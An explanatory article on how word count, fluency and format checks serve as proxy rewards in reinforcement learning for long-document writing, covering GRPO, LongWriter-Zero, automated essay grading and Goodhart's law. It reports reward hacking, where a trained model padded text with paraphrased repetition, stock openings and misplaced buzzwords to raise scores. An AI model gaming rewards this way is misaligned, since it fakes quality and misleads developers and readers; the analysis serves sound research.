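# Fluency, word count and valid format as cheap stand-ins for document quality in reinforcement learning

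## What are proxy metrics of document quality, and why are they used as rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring its actions, and adjusting it to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model that writes documents, each action is a whole document, such as an essay, a market report or a short story, and the score is a single number called the *reward*. This number is the model's only information about good writing at this stage, so what the model learns depends heavily on how the designer computes the reward.

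The designer wants documents that are correct, relevant and useful to their readers. This quality is the *target*, and it can't be measured quickly because somebody has to read the document and often check it as well. A *proxy* is a measure that tends to rise with the target and that training rewards in its place. Word count, fluency and format validity are common proxies in work on long documents. They seem sensible because a competent writer asked for a 3,000-word essay usually hands in about 3,000 words of readable prose in the expected layout. A draft that lacks these features is therefore usually worse, although a draft can have all of them and still be wrong or empty.

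### How reinforcement learning trains a writer

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War. The model writes several drafts, which differ because it picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the documents it may write for a given prompt. A scoring procedure gives each draft a reward. An update then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more probable and drafts like the low-scoring ones less so. The next step uses a new prompt and the updated policy.

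In mathematics and programming, the score can measure something very close to the real goal, since a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. *Writer-R1* (2026) contrasts these direct signals with open-ended writing, which requires judging several interacting qualities. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026), a paper on scientific writing, says that long-form training commonly relies on models of human preference or heuristic scoring functions.

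A *reward model*, the first of these kinds, learns from many pairs of documents written for the same prompt, in which people have marked the better one. It learns to give each document a single score, with the preferred document scoring higher, and can then score new drafts without human readers. A *judge* is a language model instructed to score a document or check it against stated criteria, often in the form of a *rubric*, a list of weighted points that the judge checks separately. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a story-writing model this way, using a rubric with six dimensions that add points, such as narrative arc and character depth, and ten that subtract points, such as over-explanation and generic language. Reward models and judges are also proxies, though broader ones than a word count.

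Much recent work on long documents uses an update rule with the name GRPO, for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ drafts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each draft gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four drafts for the same prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update reinforces the two drafts above the average and discourages the other two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a text compares with others from the same prompt.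 Four bad essays with this spread of scores would therefore produce the same advantages as four good ones, and a group with identical scores produces no learning signal.

A *KL penalty* can restrain the process. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's, and the original form of GRPO subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the quantity that training maximises. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the penalty is meant to limit how far the trained model can deviate from the reference model. Since the starting model learned from ordinary human text, the penalty also helps keep the trained model's writing ordinary. Several projects have removed it, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to make exploration easier, and *ACE-RL* (2025), which trains models on long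 documents. GRPO still clips each update to limit how much the policy changes in one step, but many small steps in the same direction can add up to a large change.

### How each proxy turns into a number

Word count is the simplest of the three metrics. A program counts the words and a formula converts the count into a reward. If the reward rises with the count, a longer text always scores higher. Most published designs instead reward closeness to an expected length, but they differ in whether they penalise text for being too short, too long or both. *UniCreative* (2026) sets a minimum for long pieces and subtracts points in proportion to the shortfall, up to a cap. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains systems to gather information from the web, penalises only answers longer than a threshold. *ACE-RL* allows a 20% deviation from the expected length, beyond which the reward decays.

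Fluency has two common measures. One is likelihood: a language model reads the draft word by word and assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the score,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of words (strictly tokens, the word fragments that language models process). Predictable, grammatical text scores high and garbled text scores low. A false sentence in familiar phrasing can easily outscore a true one in unusual phrasing. The other measure is a learned style score, where a reward model or a classifier trained on human ratings rates how well the prose reads. This second kind can pick up more than smoothness, and designers usually hope that it does.

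A short program, such as a parser or pattern check, measures format validity by testing whether the text has the required parts in the required order. *WideSeek-R1* checks whether the answer is valid Markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, lists and tables. It also sets the whole reward to zero when the output breaks the required format, regardless of its content. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on reasoning about video, gives 0 for a violation, 0.5 when the basic tag structure is present, and 1 when all the required reasoning steps also appear inside it. Such checks can run on any kind of text, but they test only its format, not its content. *UniCreative* calls structural adherence necessary but insufficient for high quality.

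### What a careful reading costs

Proxies are used mostly because human ratings take too much time and money to collect in large numbers. In the human evaluation for *POLARIS*, two freelance readers rated 60 pieces each, averaging between 8 and 15 minutes a piece. The work took about a week and cost $650 in total, or a little over $5 per rating. *RAVEL* (2026), which tests how well language models compose texts, paid its 36 writing experts $10 for each set of nine scores, or slightly more than $1 per score.

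The time and money needed to judge one draft are modest, but they add up over a training run. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a writing model for 150 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 32 drafts per prompt, which makes 1,024 drafts per step and 153,600 in total. At eight minutes a draft, one reader would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, and at the *RAVEL* price the bill would be around $170,000. The delay is arguably worse than the bill, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so training would have to stop 150 times while people read the drafts.

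A judge is far cheaper. Rajendhran and colleagues put the judge's fees at about $60 for a full training run. Their run had 160 steps, with eight prompts per step and six stories per prompt, so judging each story cost less than a cent. Counting words or checking tags costs almost nothing, takes milliseconds, and gives the same result every time.

Human readers disagree about document quality. The two readers for *POLARIS* differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. Their Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.36 for the overall score, compared with 0.71 for the experts in *RAVEL*. An expert's score is therefore also an imperfect measure of quality, though a much closer one than a word count. Learned reward models are weakest on long documents. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long texts, found that current models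 still can't score these texts reliably, and that their performance varies with the length of the text and the position of an error within it.

### LongWriter-Zero, a reward with all three

*LongWriter-Zero* is a good case to study because its reward includes length, a learned measure of writing quality, and format, and because its developers describe what went wrong. Wu, Bai and their colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Tsinghua University wanted a model that could write coherent text thousands of words long. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books and reports. They then applied GRPO using writing requests from real users of chat systems. They set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to zero, so no penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

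For the length reward, another language model first predicts a suitable range of words for each request. If the request states a number, the range is that number plus or minus 10%, so a request for a 3,000-word essay gives a range from 2,700 to 3,300. Where the request names no number the model estimates one; for "write a high school essay" the instructions give 800 to 1,000 as an example. A draft of $L$ words then earns

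$$
r_{\text{length}} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le L \le L_{\text{upper}} \\[4pt]
\dfrac{L}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } L < L_{\text{lower}} \\[8pt]
\dfrac{L_{\max} - L}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } L > L_{\text{upper}}
\end{cases}
$$

A draft of the essay gets the full reward of 1 if it has between 2,700 and 3,300 words. A shorter draft gets its word count divided by 2,700, so 1,350 words gets 0.5 and 2,430 words gets 0.9. Above 3,300 words, the reward falls linearly to zero at $L_{\max}$. The paper doesn't specify $L_{\max}$, but if it were 6,600, a draft of 4,950 words would get 0.5.

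Word count is the only property of the draft that this formula uses. If the 1,350-word draft appeared twice in a row, its length reward would rise from 0.5 to 1.

The writing reward comes from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B. Human annotators had labelled pairs of texts for the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{write}}(x, y_w) - r_{\text{write}}(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

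Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first text. Equal scores give 50%; a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The loss shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the choices people made. Wu and colleagues intend the score to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a later paper on reward models for writing, calls these attributes coarse-grained, which seems fair because one number has to stand for all of them. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that the model does not try to cover fine-grained factuality. Nothing else in the reward covers it either, so an essay with invented dates loses points only if they make it read worse.

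The format reward checks whether the output consists of exactly one thinking segment, in which the model plans, followed by exactly one answer segment with the finished text. This is a fairly narrow check, since it ignores the document's headings and sections. The format reward also subtracts points for repeated content, a penalty Wu and colleagues added because a model rewarded for length can easily reach the required length with nearly identical paragraphs.

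The remaining problem is how to combine three scores on different scales. A plain average would let the component with the largest numbers dominate. *LongWriter-Zero* therefore rescales each reward within its group of drafts to a common range from −1 to 1, computes a separate advantage from each, and averages the advantages:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

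This is an *additive reward*, so a draft can make up for points lost on one criterion by gaining them on another. Suppose a sharp, well-argued draft of 1,350 words is compared with a padded one of 3,000. The short draft has advantages of +0.8 for writing and −1 for length, the padded draft has −0.8 and +1, and both have 0 for format because their format scores are equal. The short draft averages −0.07 and the padded one +0.07, so the update pushes the policy towards padding. These numbers are invented, but the method combines advantages in this way. Normalising stops length or format from dominating the writing score just because its raw values are larger, but it also fixes their combined share at two thirds. Once every draft in a group has the right tags and little repetition, the format term no longer separates the drafts, and length counts exactly as much as writing.

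### What the training achieved

The results were strong on the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues chose. WritingBench has 1,200 writing prompts, and a small critic model scores each answer from 1 to 10 on criteria specific to the prompt. Arena-Write, which the team built itself, has 100 user requests. A judge compares each answer with those of six other models, and the wins and losses determine an Elo rating, as in chess.

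| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after supervised training on synthetic long texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no thinking segment, no extra pretraining | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking segment, no extra pretraining | 8.12 | 1221 |
| LongWriter-Zero, complete | 8.69 | 1447 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 8.55 | 1343 |

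The third row shows that the method can beat supervised training, where a model imitates example texts. In the second row, the model trained with the composite reward but without the thinking segment and the extra pretraining scored below the supervised one on both tests, although its Arena-Write rating had climbed from about 200 to over 600 during training. The experiments vary the thinking segment and the pretraining but not the individual rewards, so they don't show how much the rewards for length, writing score and format each contributed.

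The Arena-Write figures should also be treated with some caution because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is the model from which the writing reward model was built, and the two may well favor the same kinds of writing. Wu and colleagues warn that the small critic model used to score WritingBench may be vulnerable to tricks of wording. They also compared *LongWriter-Zero* with six rivals on 200 user requests, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because it came from a different developer than any of the competitors. *LongWriter-Zero* won more than 62% of the comparisons against the strongest rival and 98.2% against the weakest. Three human annotators then compared it with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 had, which lowered the win rate somewhat, but they still preferred *LongWriter-Zero* overall. Their preference is the paper's best evidence that the writing improved for readers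 and not only in scores given by models.

### What went wrong

Wu and colleagues also report *reward hacking*, in which the proxy rises but the target stays the same or gets worse. Some stories opened with a stock phrase such as "Early morning" because the writing reward model reliably gave such openings high scores. Other drafts reached the required length by repeating earlier passages with slight rewording; the repetition penalty caught plain copying but missed much of the paraphrase. The reward model had also learned from its preference data to favor certain impressive terms, such as "quantum entanglement" and "neural manifold", and the policy began inserting them where they didn't belong. The team strengthened its structural checks and repetition detection, and says this greatly reduced the most common hacks but didn't eliminate the problem.

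An outside test suggests that a good deal remained. Rajendhran and colleagues gave the released model 180 story prompts with requested lengths from 1,000 to 12,000 words. It wrote about 10,000 words almost regardless of the requested length. When asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, it wrote a median of 10,990. In a typical output, 58% of the non-empty lines repeated earlier lines word for word. The model scored −27.1 on the *POLARIS* rubric, which allows negative scores, while an untuned model with 9 billion parameters scored +18.5.

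Rajendhran and colleagues are a rival team, and they tested *LongWriter-Zero* on the rubric they had used to train their own model. They note that their short-fiction prompts differ in style and length from those *LongWriter-Zero* trained on. They did not show the judge the requested length, so the stories lost marks for repetition and drift in the excess words but not directly for running long. They also ran the model on WritingBench and on LongBench-Write, another benchmark for long texts. Its outputs there averaged only 2,500 to 3,400 words, and the repetition score fell from 0.69 to between 0.11 and 0.13. The model's high benchmark scores are compatible with its dismal story scores because the copying grows with the length of the output, and the benchmark outputs were mostly too short to trigger it.

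## Why is a proxy easier to satisfy than the quality it stands for?

Copying was an easy way for *LongWriter-Zero* to reach a word count. Most proxies for document quality allow similar shortcuts, for four separate reasons.

### More documents pass than are good

Satisfying a proxy is usually necessary for quality, or nearly so, but it isn't sufficient. A good 3,000-word history essay passes a check on length and format, and so does the same essay with all its dates wrong. Suppose the essay gives twenty dates, each with ten plausible years to choose from. Then there are $10^{20}$ versions with the same length and layout, and only one of them has every date right.

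Counting versions overstates the problem somewhat, since a language model doesn't pick dates at random and would never write most of those essays. But a reward that scores them all the same doesn't move the policy towards the correct one.

A document can do badly on some proxies and still be good. KCUR's *Computers Grade Essays Fast ... But Not Always Well* (2012) describes how Mark Shermis, a dean of education at the University of Akron, ran the Gettysburg Address through an early essay-grading program, which gave it 2s and 3s on a six-point scale. The speech has only 271 words, which probably lowered its scores.

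### Working on one passage at a time

A writer can satisfy most proxies by changing one passage without looking at the rest. A new heading takes one line, and a new paragraph anywhere raises the word count. Fluent prose takes more skill, but a writer can still polish each sentence by looking only at the sentences around it.

Unlike fluency, coherence depends on the whole text. If a market report gives annual sales as $40 million in its summary and $14 million in a table on page nine, both passages may be well written, and the fault shows only when they are compared. A report with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences that could contradict each other.

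A likelihood score takes earlier words into account, so a strong language model may well assign the $14 million a low probability. But the score averages log probability over the whole text. If the wrong figure lowers the total log probability by 5 in a report of 3,000 tokens, the average falls by less than 0.002. One awkward phrase elsewhere could easily lower it as much.

Correctness also depends on facts that aren't in the text. Les Perelman, who directed writing programs at MIT and has long criticised machine grading, complained in *TIME* that a computerised essay reader "doesn't care if you say the War of 1812 started in 1945". That sentence is fluent and grammatical, and a reader can catch the error only by knowing about the war.

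Jacobs's *More states rely on robo-graders for essay tests* summarises a radio report on essay-grading programs. In the report, Nitin Madnani, a scientist who develops such programs at the testing company Educational Testing Service (ETS), admits that they won't detect invented facts. He adds that human readers don't have time to check facts either. That seems fair, and the same problem can affect reinforcement learning. If the people whose preferences train a reward model didn't check the facts, their choices can't teach it to do so.

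### What the starting model can already do

Reinforcement learning makes some behaviours more frequent, so it works best on those the policy already shows. Pretraining exposes a language model to a great many documents with headings, bullet points and polite conclusions, and the model can produce these in almost any draft.

A user might ask a model to assess the risks in a factory's supply chain and attach the supplier contracts. The model will readily write a section headed "Risks" that mentions strikes, exchange rates and bad weather. It might notice in only one draft out of a hundred that the sole supplier of one part may leave in March, because that takes careful reading of the contracts. Training only has to make an existing habit more regular to get the heading into every draft, but getting the contracts right requires an ability that the model barely has and that training must build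 up.

Proxies overlap with a model's existing habits because designers choose proxies that are common in competent writing, and pretraining teaches a model whatever is common in the writing it learns from.

### Checking for presence, truth and harm

Some properties of a document are easier to score than others. A judge can confirm that a medicine leaflet states a dose by finding one sentence with a number of milligrams in it, but needs reliable medical knowledge or a reference to confirm that the dose is right.

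Harmful additions are even harder to catch. To confirm that the leaflet contains nothing dangerous, the judge has to check each sentence for every way it might hurt a patient, and a rubric can only subtract points for harms someone anticipated.

A policy can earn points by mentioning the right things without doing anything useful with them. *MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, tests for this by removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

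Harmless sentences can also do damage by making a reply too long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which examines rubric-based training mainly on medical questions, reproduces a reply in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. This reply would meet a criterion that only requires the advice to be present, but someone in an emergency might never read that far.

### Equal reward, unequal cost

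These differences in difficulty would matter less if the reward took account of them, but an additive reward doesn't. Suppose a rubric has $m$ criteria with positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that add up to $W$. Let $s_j$ be 1 if a document meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j s_j$$

Now let $p_j$ be the probability that a document from the policy meets criterion $j$. Over many documents the average of $s_j$ is $p_j$, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected reward is

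$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{w_j}{W}\, p_j$$

This holds whether or not the criteria depend on one another. The gain from raising one probability while the others stay fixed is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_j} = \frac{w_j}{W}$$

The right-hand side is the criterion's share of the total weight. It doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet or how often the policy already meets it.

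For example, a rubric for market reports might have four criteria worth 0.25 each: an executive summary, the names of five competitors, at least 2,000 words, and a correct estimate of the market's size. A model that goes from including the summary in 50% of its reports to 90% gains 0.1 in expected reward. It would gain the same amount by raising its rate of correct estimates from 1% to 41%, which is likely to be far harder.

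The designer could triple the estimate's weight, making it half of the total and the summary a sixth. This helps, but may not be enough. If a given amount of training can raise the summary's probability by 40 percentage points or the estimate's by 2, the summary adds about 0.067 to the expected total and the estimate adds 0.01.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sums this argument up as "Equal reward, unequal cost". In its example, a medical answer can earn the same points for correctly deciding how urgently the patient needs care as for reminding them to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't do reliably, while pretraining already lets it produce the reminder with almost no further learning. Maximising expected reward therefore doesn't favour the decision over the reminder.

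The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what the optimiser will do. A document that meets all the criteria still earns the highest reward, so the objective doesn't favour the easy ones in themselves. If the policy could learn to write that document, the easy points might do little harm. The argument is stronger when the policy lacks the necessary ability, when training ends too early, or when the easy material gets in the way of the hard material. In those cases, an additive reward lets the policy make up for a missing decision by adding more reminders.

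*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly criticizes weighted sums because good performance on optional criteria can offset failures on essential ones. Rubric designers often don't intend this. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describe an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response", but in a weighted sum the response loses only that criterion's share of the points. If an essential criterion has a weight of 5 and ten optional criteria have a weight of 1 each, a response that misses the essential criterion but meets every optional one gets 10 points out of 15, the same as a response that meets the essential criterion and half of the optional ones.

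### Why training finds the easy criterion first

GRPO gives easy criteria a further advantage, because it learns only from differences between drafts in the same group. *CoCA* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to individual criteria, shows that a draft's advantage splits exactly into one part per criterion. Before any division by the standard deviation, the part that criterion $j$ contributes to the advantage of draft $i$ is

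$$A_{ij} = \frac{w_j\,(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j)}{W}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the draft's score on that criterion and $\bar{s}_j$ is the group's average score on it. If all the drafts miss a criterion, each score equals the average and the part is zero for every draft. The same happens if they all meet it. With $G$ drafts in a group, each of which meets the criterion with probability $p$, the chance of getting no contrast is

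$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table calculates this for groups of eight, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and groups of 32, as in *LongWriter-Zero*. The probabilities $p$ are invented for illustration, and in a real run they would vary by prompt.

| Share of drafts that meet the criterion | Groups of 8 with no contrast | Groups of 32 with no contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
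| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

If only 1% of drafts contain a correct estimate, about 92% of groups of eight drafts will have none, and those groups carry no signal about it. If half of the drafts follow a format, fewer than 1% of groups will have all eight drafts following it or all eight failing to. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per training step, so about five groups per step would carry any signal about the estimate, while 63 or 64 would carry one about the format. Larger groups help, but the policy has to write every extra draft and the judge has to score it.

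The last row of the table is more encouraging because once nearly every draft follows the format, the remaining criteria decide the advantages. But a rubric with thirty criteria may still have plenty of other easy ones by then, and drafts can always score higher on a criterion with no upper limit, such as a reward that keeps rising with length.

Even when a group contains a success, the update can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose there are five criteria of equal weight and only one draft in eight meets the hard one. Meeting it adds $(1 - \tfrac{1}{8})/5 = 0.175$ to that draft's advantage. If the same draft misses two easy criteria, each met by half of the group, it loses 0.1 for each. If the drafts don't differ on the other two criteria, its advantage is −0.025, and the update makes the only draft that met the hard criterion slightly less probable. *CoCA* notes that standard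 training applies a draft's total advantage to every token, so the passage that met the hard criterion gets the same push as the rest.

### Sixty years of grading essays by computer

Ellis Page encountered the difference between quality and its measurable signs when he started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. His team coined two terms for it, which *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) defines. A *trin* is an intrinsic quality that interests a human judge, such as apt word choice. A *prox* is something a computer can measure to approximate a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Trins and proxes correspond closely to targets and proxies in reinforcement learning.

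The team's first program measured 30 proxes in 272 essays by school students, including average word length and the number of words, commas and spelling errors. At least four teachers had judged each essay, and the team used regression to find the weights that best predicted their judgments from the proxes. Essay length had a correlation of 0.32 with the judgments, and average word length had a correlation of 0.51. All 30 proxes together reached 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Page then used weights from one set of essays to grade 138 essays by other students. He reported that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell the computer's grades from those of the four human judges.

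Page admitted that his programs "largely ignored order and sequence", although word order is crucial to a human reader. Rearranging an essay's paragraphs would therefore have changed its grade very little. In a later test on five traits, the proxes did worst on organization, with a corrected correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.78 for ideas. This is only weak support for the idea that local measures miss the structure of the whole, because the next-lowest correlation, 0.69, was for mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), which are local features.

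He was still confident in the method by the time of a trial on essays from a teacher licensing exam, when he told Education Week (1995) that "the proxes do a good job". That was a reasonable view of essays whose writers weren't trying to score well on the proxes. KCUR's report includes a defence of the method even when writers are trying to do so, which is that a student who knows the elements of an A essay and can combine them is probably a good writer already. This is plausible for people, because they tend to acquire a large vocabulary and something to say at about the same time.

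Perelman tested the claim with a program that writes meaningless essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, which he and three undergraduates built in four weekly meetings in 2014. Given one to three keywords, the program writes an essay of long, rare words in roughly grammatical sentences. An essay containing the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" got the highest possible score from e-rater. This ETS program supplied one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. Perelman submitted the essays through the exam's official practice website.

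He lists the results in *BABEL Generator*, a page on his own site. Of the 38 essays with a normal score, four got a 4, 18 got a 5 and 16 got a 6, the maximum. The four lowest-scoring essays all had fewer than 540 words, and every essay that got a 6 had at least 896. To make the longer essays, the team generated two from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. Another essay failed, at least partly because its 1,071 words exceeded the limit.

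Perelman compares proxies to the bookshelves in a house. Full shelves suggest a well-read owner, but a decorator can also fill them with books bought by the foot, which the owner may never read.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), two of whom worked at the test maker ETS, confirmed his finding on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 exam prompts, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version was noticeably stricter on three of the five exam tasks, but the scores were "still much higher than deserved". Their explanation is close to the argument about additive rewards. E-rater feeds its measures of good writing into a linear regression, and BABEL essays have enough of the right features, such as varied sentences and no spelling errors, to get a high total.

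Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays. It separated generated essays from real ones without error on a test set of 41,260. Among roughly 435,000 real exam essays, it flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. The researchers add that in important exams, an essay goes to another human grader when the automated scorer, e-rater, and the first human grader disagree widely. Reinforcement learning usually lacks this safeguard because nobody reads most of the drafts.

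The classifier used the same features as e-rater, so it was no better at measuring meaning. It worked because BABEL's vocabulary is so extreme that it hardly overlaps with any real student's. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, the average relatedness in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower on average for all five tasks, but their scores overlapped considerably with those of real essays on a task that required students to compare two sources. This measure ignores word order too, so scrambling the words of a sensible essay would not change its score.

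Perelman replied that the classifier solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can use BABEL in an exam. Students can still memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he says test-preparation companies teach them to exploit e-rater's weaknesses.

The evidence on how well such milder tricks work is mixed. In one ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues cite, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left the score unchanged for 80 to 90% of essays. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. According to an annotated bibliography from Cal State LA, an ETS report describes cruder tricks, with e-rater giving a 6 to some essays that just repeated whole paragraphs. It underrated essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

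A language model in training is better placed to satisfy a proxy than either the students or BABEL. It can write fluent text on the right subject, so its vocabulary wouldn't give it away, and it gets a score for each of its many thousands of drafts.

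## Why does a correlation with quality fail once the proxy is rewarded?

A correlation between length and quality describes documents written before length was rewarded. Designers who defend a word-count reward usually cite such a correlation. People rated a sample of documents and gave the longer ones better ratings on average, so the designers infer that rewarding length should improve the writing. The correlation may well be real, and it's a decent guide for choosing among drafts that a model already writes, but it doesn't predict what the model will write after training has changed how it reaches a given length.

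### Choosing the longest of sixteen drafts

An invented example puts numbers on the difference. Suppose each draft has an amount of content $C$, such as relevant facts and arguments, and an amount of padding $F$, such as repetition and empty introductions. Both are deviations from the model's average draft, so the average draft has $C = 0$ and $F = 0$. They vary independently, follow normal distributions and have a standard deviation of 1. Content and padding both add words, but padding makes the document worse:

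$$L = C + F, \qquad Q = C - \tfrac{1}{2}F$$

Here $L$ is the word count and $Q$ the quality, also as deviations from the average. The covariance of the two is $1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5$, and their variances are 2 and 1.25, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.25}} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose the model now writes 16 drafts and we keep the longest. If draft lengths are normally distributed, the longest is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Expected quality rises with length in proportion to the correlation, so the longest draft is on average $0.32 \times 1.77 \approx 0.56$ standard deviations better than the mean. Half of its extra length is padding, but the extra content more than makes up for it. This crude measure improves the result because the model itself hasn't changed and would have written the same drafts anyway.

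### Training the writer on the same measure

Suppose instead that the writer can choose $C$ and $F$, subject to a limit on effort:

$$4C^2 + F^2 \le 20$$

The squares mean that each further unit uses more of the budget than the last, and the 4 means that content uses four times as much as the same amount of padding. The 20 only sets the scale. The document is longest when one more unit of content would use as much of the budget as one more unit of padding. These marginal amounts are $8C$ and $2F$, so $F = 4C$, and the budget then allows $C = 1$ and $F = 4$. The document is 5 units longer than before, and its quality is $1 - 2 = -1$, about 0.9 standard deviations below the old average.

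| How the document comes about | Content | Padding | Word count | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of 16 existing drafts | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.50 | +0.62 |
| Effort spent to maximise length | +1.00 | +4.00 | +5.00 | −1.00 |
| Effort spent on content alone | +2.24 | 0 | +2.24 | +2.24 |
| Effort spent to maximise quality | +1.58 | −3.16 | −1.58 | +3.16 |

The last row assumes that cutting padding takes as much effort as adding it. Even so, the best document is shorter than the average one, although length and quality were positively correlated in the original drafts.

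The result depends on how much effort a unit of content takes relative to a unit of padding. If that ratio is $k$, the writer adds $k$ units of padding per unit of content, and quality changes by $C(1 - k/2)$. Quality therefore rises when $k$ is below 2 and falls when $k$ is above 2. The correlation among the original drafts is 0.32 in either case, so the designer can't use it to predict whether quality will rise or fall.

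A language model has no effort budget in the ordinary sense, and GRPO, which reinforces above-average drafts, looks more like repeated selection. Early in training, it may therefore keep the quality gains that come from choosing the longest draft. To a first approximation, an update under a length reward raises average content in proportion to the variance of content among the current drafts, and average padding in proportion to the variance of padding. While the two variances are equal, content and padding rise at the same rate and quality improves.

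But the drafts change during training. Suppose the model soon uses most of the facts it can supply, so that its drafts differ less in content, and the standard deviation of $C$ falls to 0.5 while that of $F$ stays at 1. Padding now has four times the variance of content, so each update adds four units of padding per unit of content, as in the effort model. The covariance of length and quality among the new drafts is $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$, and the correlation has fallen from 0.32 to −0.32. The reward formula has not changed, and a designer who relies on the original ratings would have no reason to suspect a problem.

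### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms for this failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, while causal and adversarial failures involve someone acting on the system.

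Choosing the longest of 16 drafts produces the *regressional* form. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. The longest draft is 1.77 standard deviations above average in length but only 0.56 in quality, so its length overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens with any inexact measure. It's fairly harmless, since the chosen draft is still better than a random one.

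In the *extremal* form, selection reaches documents so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose the sources available for a document support only two units of content above the average. A draft can then reach $L = 7$ only with at least five units of padding, and its quality is at best −0.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate.

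Selection reaches such drafts more easily when extreme padding is more common. If padding is normally distributed, a draft with five extra units turns up about once in 3.5 million. Real padding can have a much longer tail, because a model that starts copying its own paragraphs can go on for thousands of words. The longest drafts are then nearly all padding. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful.

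The *causal* form occurs when the designer changes the measure directly. For example, a designer might prevent the model from ending its text before 3,000 words because long documents had been better in the past. Those documents were long partly because their writers had more to say, and forcing the model to keep writing doesn't supply that extra content. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher raising students' grades by altering the records.

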